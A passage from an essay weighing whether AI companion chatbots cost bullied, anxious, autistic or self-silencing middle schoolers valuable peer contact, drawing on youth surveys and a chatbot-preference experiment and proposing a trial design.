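The second premise is weakest for the boy with nobody to sit with. He has little friendly contact to lose after school, and a chatbot doesn't change who is in his classes. It might make his evenings less lonely and give him one conversation a day in which nobody insults him. That relief has value even if he learns nothing from it.

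He could lose the chance to make a first friend. For *The Power of Friendship* (1999), Hodges and colleagues followed 393 fourth and fifth graders for a year. Being bullied predicted worsening emotional and behavioral problems only in children without a mutual best friend. The boy may therefore not need his whole class to like him, but he does need to keep looking for a friend.

Suppose he would normally approach other children ten times in a year, such as by asking a boy in the chess club to play online, and that each approach has a 10% chance of leading to a friendship. His chance of making at least one friend is 65%. If the chatbot makes his evenings comfortable enough that he makes only five approaches, the chance falls to 41%. He might have given up only a few hours with peers, so the change would barely show up in a study of how he spent his time.

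Some evidence suggests that bullied children use chatbots differently from other children. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes Surgo Health's survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, in which those who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be "emotionally entangled" users. A selection effect could explain this result.

Many isolated children may not use chatbots at all, so a teacher who looks for lonely children only among heavy chatbot users could miss them. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* reports that people who rarely or never used AI were the most socially isolated group in a 2026 survey by the Rithm Project, a nonprofit that studies human connection. This group also had the lowest socioeconomic status, which could explain both their isolation and their lack of AI use.

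### A socially anxious child

A socially anxious girl may expect to say something stupid and so avoid classmates who would be happy to talk to her. A chatbot lets her talk without that fear, but it also lets her avoid the moments she most needs to get used to, such as speaking first or waiting to see how someone reacts.

She may know how to hold a conversation, at least with her sister. If so, she needs confidence more than new skills, which weakens the fourth premise. A chatbot could help her rehearse a question for the next day, and she would already know roughly how to ask it. The third premise also looks weaker, since sitting silently among classmates for six hours a day probably teaches her little.

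The best evidence on what anxious children like in a chatbot comes from *I am here for you*, an experiment that Pilyoung Kim and two colleagues published in December 2025. They recruited 284 US parent-child pairs online. The children were 11 to 15, with an average age of 13, and a third had received a mental health diagnosis.

Each child read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored the student's ideas. One chatbot was warm, spoke like a friend and said it cared. The other was also supportive, but it talked about students in general and said that AI doesn't experience feelings. The children rated both chatbots and then said which they would rather use in their own lives.

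Of the 253 children who chose one or both chatbots, 66.8% preferred the warm one, 13.8% preferred the machine-like one and 19.4% liked both equally. Another 27 didn't want to chat with either. Parents choosing for their children picked the warm chatbot less often, at 53.4%. The children found the warm chatbot more trustworthy and felt closer to it, but didn't find it significantly more helpful.

| Measure | Who answered | Children who chose the warm chatbot, compared with those who chose the machine-like one |
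|---|---|---|
| Family relationships | Parents | 5.3 points worse |
| Anxiety | Children | 6.4 points higher |
| Stress | Children | 4.2 points higher |
| Peer relationships | Parents | No significant difference |
| Social isolation | Children | No significant difference |
| Depression | Parents | No significant difference |

On most of these scales, 50 is average and ten points is one standard deviation, so the anxiety gap is fairly large. The only significant difference in peer relationships was that children who liked both chatbots scored 4.1 points better than children who chose the warm one. Only about 35 children chose the machine-like chatbot, so the study could easily have missed a difference of three or four points between them and the others.

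Kim and colleagues conclude that warm chatbots especially appeal to vulnerable adolescents. But the children who chose the warm chatbot had an average anxiety score of 51.3, which is almost exactly normal. The small group that chose the machine-like chatbot was more unusual, averaging 44.9. It may be more accurate to say that most children like a warm chatbot and a few particularly calm ones don't.

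The experiment also compared two chatbots, so it can't show that anxious children prefer chatbots to people. It measured anxiety in general, not fear of social situations. And the children only read the conversations, whereas a child who talks to a warm chatbot every night might come to find it more appealing or irritating.

When the student wondered whether to raise the problem with the group, both chatbots recommended it, which is some evidence that a chatbot doesn't have to encourage avoidance. Only the machine-like chatbot also suggested that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally. That explanation could help a child who assumes her classmates are hostile.

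### An autistic child

An autistic boy may find it tiring to follow several people talking at once in a noisy cafeteria. Many autistic people also describe masking, which means hiding their natural behavior and copying other people's. With a chatbot, the boy can take ten minutes to reply, ask what a classmate's joke meant, or talk about trains all evening without watching for signs of boredom.

The third premise is that he would learn useful skills from his classmates instead. He might learn some, such as how to tell when a friend is upset. But he could learn mainly to mask, or that other children are dangerous. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Maïano and colleagues estimated that about 44% of school-age autistic children and teenagers experience bullying.

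His difficulties with classmates may come partly from them. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton (2012) described a "double empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people misread each other. Experiments on how well they communicate have given mixed results. But if Milton is right, the boy's classmates also lack a social skill, and he may learn more from other autistic children than from his classmates.

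A chatbot could let him avoid looking for those children. It will listen to him talk about trains, but a friend who loved trains would also listen, and would sometimes disagree about which engine was best. He loses more by spending his evenings with a chatbot if there is a railway club nearby than if his only alternative is more time with classmates who find him strange.

The fourth premise is also weaker for him, because the Noora trial gave some evidence that AI can teach autistic people a conversational skill. There is much less evidence on how autistic middle schoolers use chatbots for companionship. Only 15 of the children in Kim and colleagues' sample had an autism diagnosis, far too few to analyze separately.

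### A child who feels like a burden

Some children have good friends and still take their troubles to a chatbot. A girl might tell her friends twice about her brother's illness and decide that a third time would be too much. She can talk about him to the chatbot without feeling guilty. She would much rather tell her friends if she thought they wanted to hear it, so the first premise, that these children prefer chatbots to peers, is false in her case.

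The other premises fit her unusually well because her friends are kind and available, so confiding in them would probably do her good. Freeland Fisher, in *What we miss when we're missing relationship data*, argues that people build reciprocity by burdening one another. If the girl never asks for help, her friends may also hesitate to ask her, and they get no practice comforting someone.

For *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), Hopelab, which works on young people's mental health, and the Center for Digital Thriving interviewed 30 people aged 14 to 22 in spring 2026. Some strongly opposed using AI for emotional support, while others used it regularly. One young adult had been confiding in a friend about a partner until the friend went through a breakup and couldn't bear to hear about conflicts. The young adult then switched to a chatbot "out of respect for them".

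Others worried that people would judge them or use their secrets against them, or said that ChatGPT gave more detailed advice than their parents did. Some also noticed drawbacks. One said the chatbot's instant replies had made them "really irritated" when friends were slow to answer. A teenage girl asked why anyone would talk to a person who might disagree when they could talk to something that always agreed.

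Interviews like these can show why some people turn to chatbots, but not how common each reason is. The people who talked about burdening friends were mostly young adults, and nobody in the study was under 14. A twelve-year-old may worry less about burdening her friends and more about them repeating what she says.

The Rithm Project asked about burden in a much larger survey and published the results in March 2026 as *Youth, AI, and the Relationships That Shape Them*. It surveyed 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 across the US, according to The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*. Spark & Stitch Institute describes the sample as nationally representative and adds that young people helped write the questions and interpret the answers.

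Alison Lee, who led the research, said on the Center for the Developing Adolescent panel that her team asked people how many friends and supportive adults they had, how often they could "be real" with people, whether they knew how to ask for help, and how often they felt like a burden. The team then asked about risky AI use, including turning to AI before people when upset, feeling an urge to use it more and more, and becoming emotionally attached to it.

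The best predictor of problems was an inability to be vulnerable with others, which included feeling like a burden. Lee had expected the most isolated young people to have the most problems. Kashyap Rajesh, a student who consulted on the report, told The 74 that the number of friends and even loneliness "barely predict" dependent use.

This result would be important for Prinstein's argument, because a school that looked only for friendless children would miss many of those at risk. But some of the questions partly measure the same thing. A person who says she can't ask anyone for help will naturally say she turns to AI before people when upset. The urge to use AI more and more is a better test, because a person could feel it whether or not she had someone to confide in.

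Lee's team divided survey respondents who used AI for emotional support into "social processors" and "private processors". Both groups said they had lots of friends, according to The 74, but Freeland Fisher reports that just 7% of private processors thought there was always somebody they could go to. The urge to use AI more was also over twice as common among them as among social processors. But not always having someone to turn to sounds a lot like isolation, so the survey may mainly show that the number of friends is a poor measure of it.

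Feeling like a burden doesn't always lead to dependence on AI. Groos, who worked on the survey, reports that LGBTQ+ respondents felt like a burden more often than others but had the lowest rates of nearly every risky behavior. Part of the reason may be that 34% of them avoided AI because of their values, compared with 13.5% of other respondents. If the rates include these abstainers, LGBTQ+ users would have to be about 30% more prone to dependence than other users for the two groups to have equal rates. Feeling like a burden could still contribute to dependence among people who use AI.

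Similarly, low-income respondents were more likely to feel like a burden than high-income ones (57% compared with 42%) but much less likely to use AI. Perhaps feeling like a burden affects how young people use chatbots more than whether they start using them.

A child who hides her troubles from friends may hide her chatbot use too, and they might not suspect it because she still eats lunch with them every day. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 about using chatbots for mental health advice. Jonathan Cantor, one of the researchers, said that many appear to seek this advice without parents, clinicians or other adults knowing.

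One 24-year-old man in the Rithm survey went back to AI when he realized that people were tired of hearing him complain about the same thing. If going over a problem repeatedly makes people feel worse, as Rose found among girls, a friend who eventually changes the subject may help in a way that a chatbot won't.

### When relief leads to avoidance

A defender of Prinstein's argument can reply that these children have the most to lose by avoiding peers. Psychologists have long held that avoidance keeps social anxiety going. Clark and Wells (1995) explained that people who escape a feared situation, or try to go unnoticed in it, never find out that what they feared wouldn't have happened. Therapists therefore often treat social anxiety by helping people face such situations gradually.

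Suppose the anxious girl thinks there is an 80% chance that the children at a lunch table will laugh at her, but the real chance is 10%. Each time she sits with them, her estimate moves a third of the way from its current value to 10%. After three lunches, it is 31%. If she stays in the library with a chatbot, her estimate stays at 80%, however much better the chatbot makes her feel. She may also be less likely to try the table next week, because the library has become more pleasant.

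If the benefits of practice level off, as Laursen and Hafen suggest, an hour with a friend also matters more to this girl than to a popular classmate. So the children who get the most relief from a chatbot may also lose the most practice.

There is little evidence for this with chatbots. The closest is Hu's finding that Chinese students who felt more supported by chatbots were later more anxious about social interaction. This fits the reply, but selection could also explain it, and the students were older than middle schoolers. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that anxiety and depression at 13 predict using technology to escape or to meet social needs, which can increase dependence on AI. This helps explain why distressed children turn to AI, but it doesn't show that using it makes them more anxious.

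However, in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, adults who talked to an agreeable chatbot didn't spend less time with people. Some of the young people Hopelab interviewed used chatbots to help them approach others, for example to work out how to write to a grieving friend. No published trial appears to have tested whether a chatbot makes socially anxious or bullied middle schoolers avoid their classmates.

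A useful trial could give anxious middle schoolers either a chatbot that only comforts them or one that also helps them choose something small to try the next day, such as asking a classmate about homework. If the children with the comforting chatbot approached their classmates less and became more afraid of them, the reply would have much better support. The trial would also need a group without a chatbot, since both versions might be better or worse than no chatbot.

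Even if avoidance keeps anxiety going, the reply doesn't apply equally to all four children. The anxious girl's fear is exaggerated, so more contact should help correct it. The girl with the sick brother may be making a similar mistake about her friends, and she can find out only by telling them. But the rejected boy's fear may be accurate. If he sits at the table and the others laugh, he learns that he was right, so he needs different peers more than more practice with these ones. For the autistic boy, it depends on why he opens the chatbot. If he is afraid of other children, using the chatbot may help keep him afraid, but if he is worn out after a day of masking, he may need the rest.
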